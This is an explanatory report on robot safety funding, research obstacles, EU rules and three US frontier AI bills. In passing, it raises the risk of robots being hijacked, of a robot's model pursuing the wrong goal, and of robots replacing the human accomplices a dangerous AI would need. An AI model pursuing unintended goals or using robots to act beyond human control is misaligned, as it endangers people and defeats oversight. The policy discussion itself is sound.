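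The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Much of the $18.7 billion pays for motors, factories and staff, and companies do some safety work as part of ordinary engineering. Researchers have also studied conventional robot safety for decades. The institute wants donations for its own work, so it has an interest in making the field look neglected. Still, even 1 percent of the total would be $187 million, and nobody has identified dedicated funding close to that.

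Companies have good reason to fix common failures, because customers won't buy a robot that keeps dropping plates. The institute is more worried about robots that pass their tests and later cause unexpected harm. Competition gives companies less reason to look for rare failures, particularly those that appear only when somebody hijacks the robot or its model pursues the wrong goal.

Access to hardware and software is an obstacle, as well as money. A language-model researcher can often start with a home computer and paid access to a model, but a robot researcher may need a physical robot, simulation software and a lot of computing. The institute plans 12-week fellowships that would provide all three, as well as workshops and a free course in 2027.

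The views differ on whether it is a serious mistake that robot safety gets almost no money. If robots will soon replace the human accomplices a dangerous AI would otherwise need, funding the field is urgent. If AI would be just as dangerous without robots, the same money might do more good in alignment research or DNA screening. People who fear an automated economy might worry that safer robots would be more popular and so replace human workers faster.

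### What the law covers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many physical uses of AI.

Those duties cover AI that helps keep electricity, water, gas and road traffic safe, as well as many uses outside infrastructure, such as hiring. Developers will have to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and protect the systems against cyberattacks. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into certain regulated products, 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not cover systems used only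 for military purposes, including the weapons that worry the fourth group most.

Robots in Europe may also come under the Machinery Regulation, and Perlo and colleagues warn that the two laws overlap in confusing ways. One requires companies to keep certain safety records for a year, while the other requires at least six months. The Machinery Regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but it doesn't specify how this would work for a highly autonomous robot. Many test laboratories check materials and locking mechanisms and are not ready to judge an AI's behaviour.

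Perlo and colleagues also ask whether governments should let robots build other robots. They found no clear policy on this in the United States, Britain or the European Union. People who fear an automated economy may see this as the most important omission.

In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models:

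- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways. The government could also require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, although most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

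The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would suit people who put slower development first. All three proposals focus on the most advanced models. The much smaller models that run many robots might not count as frontier AI, however many robots they controlled.
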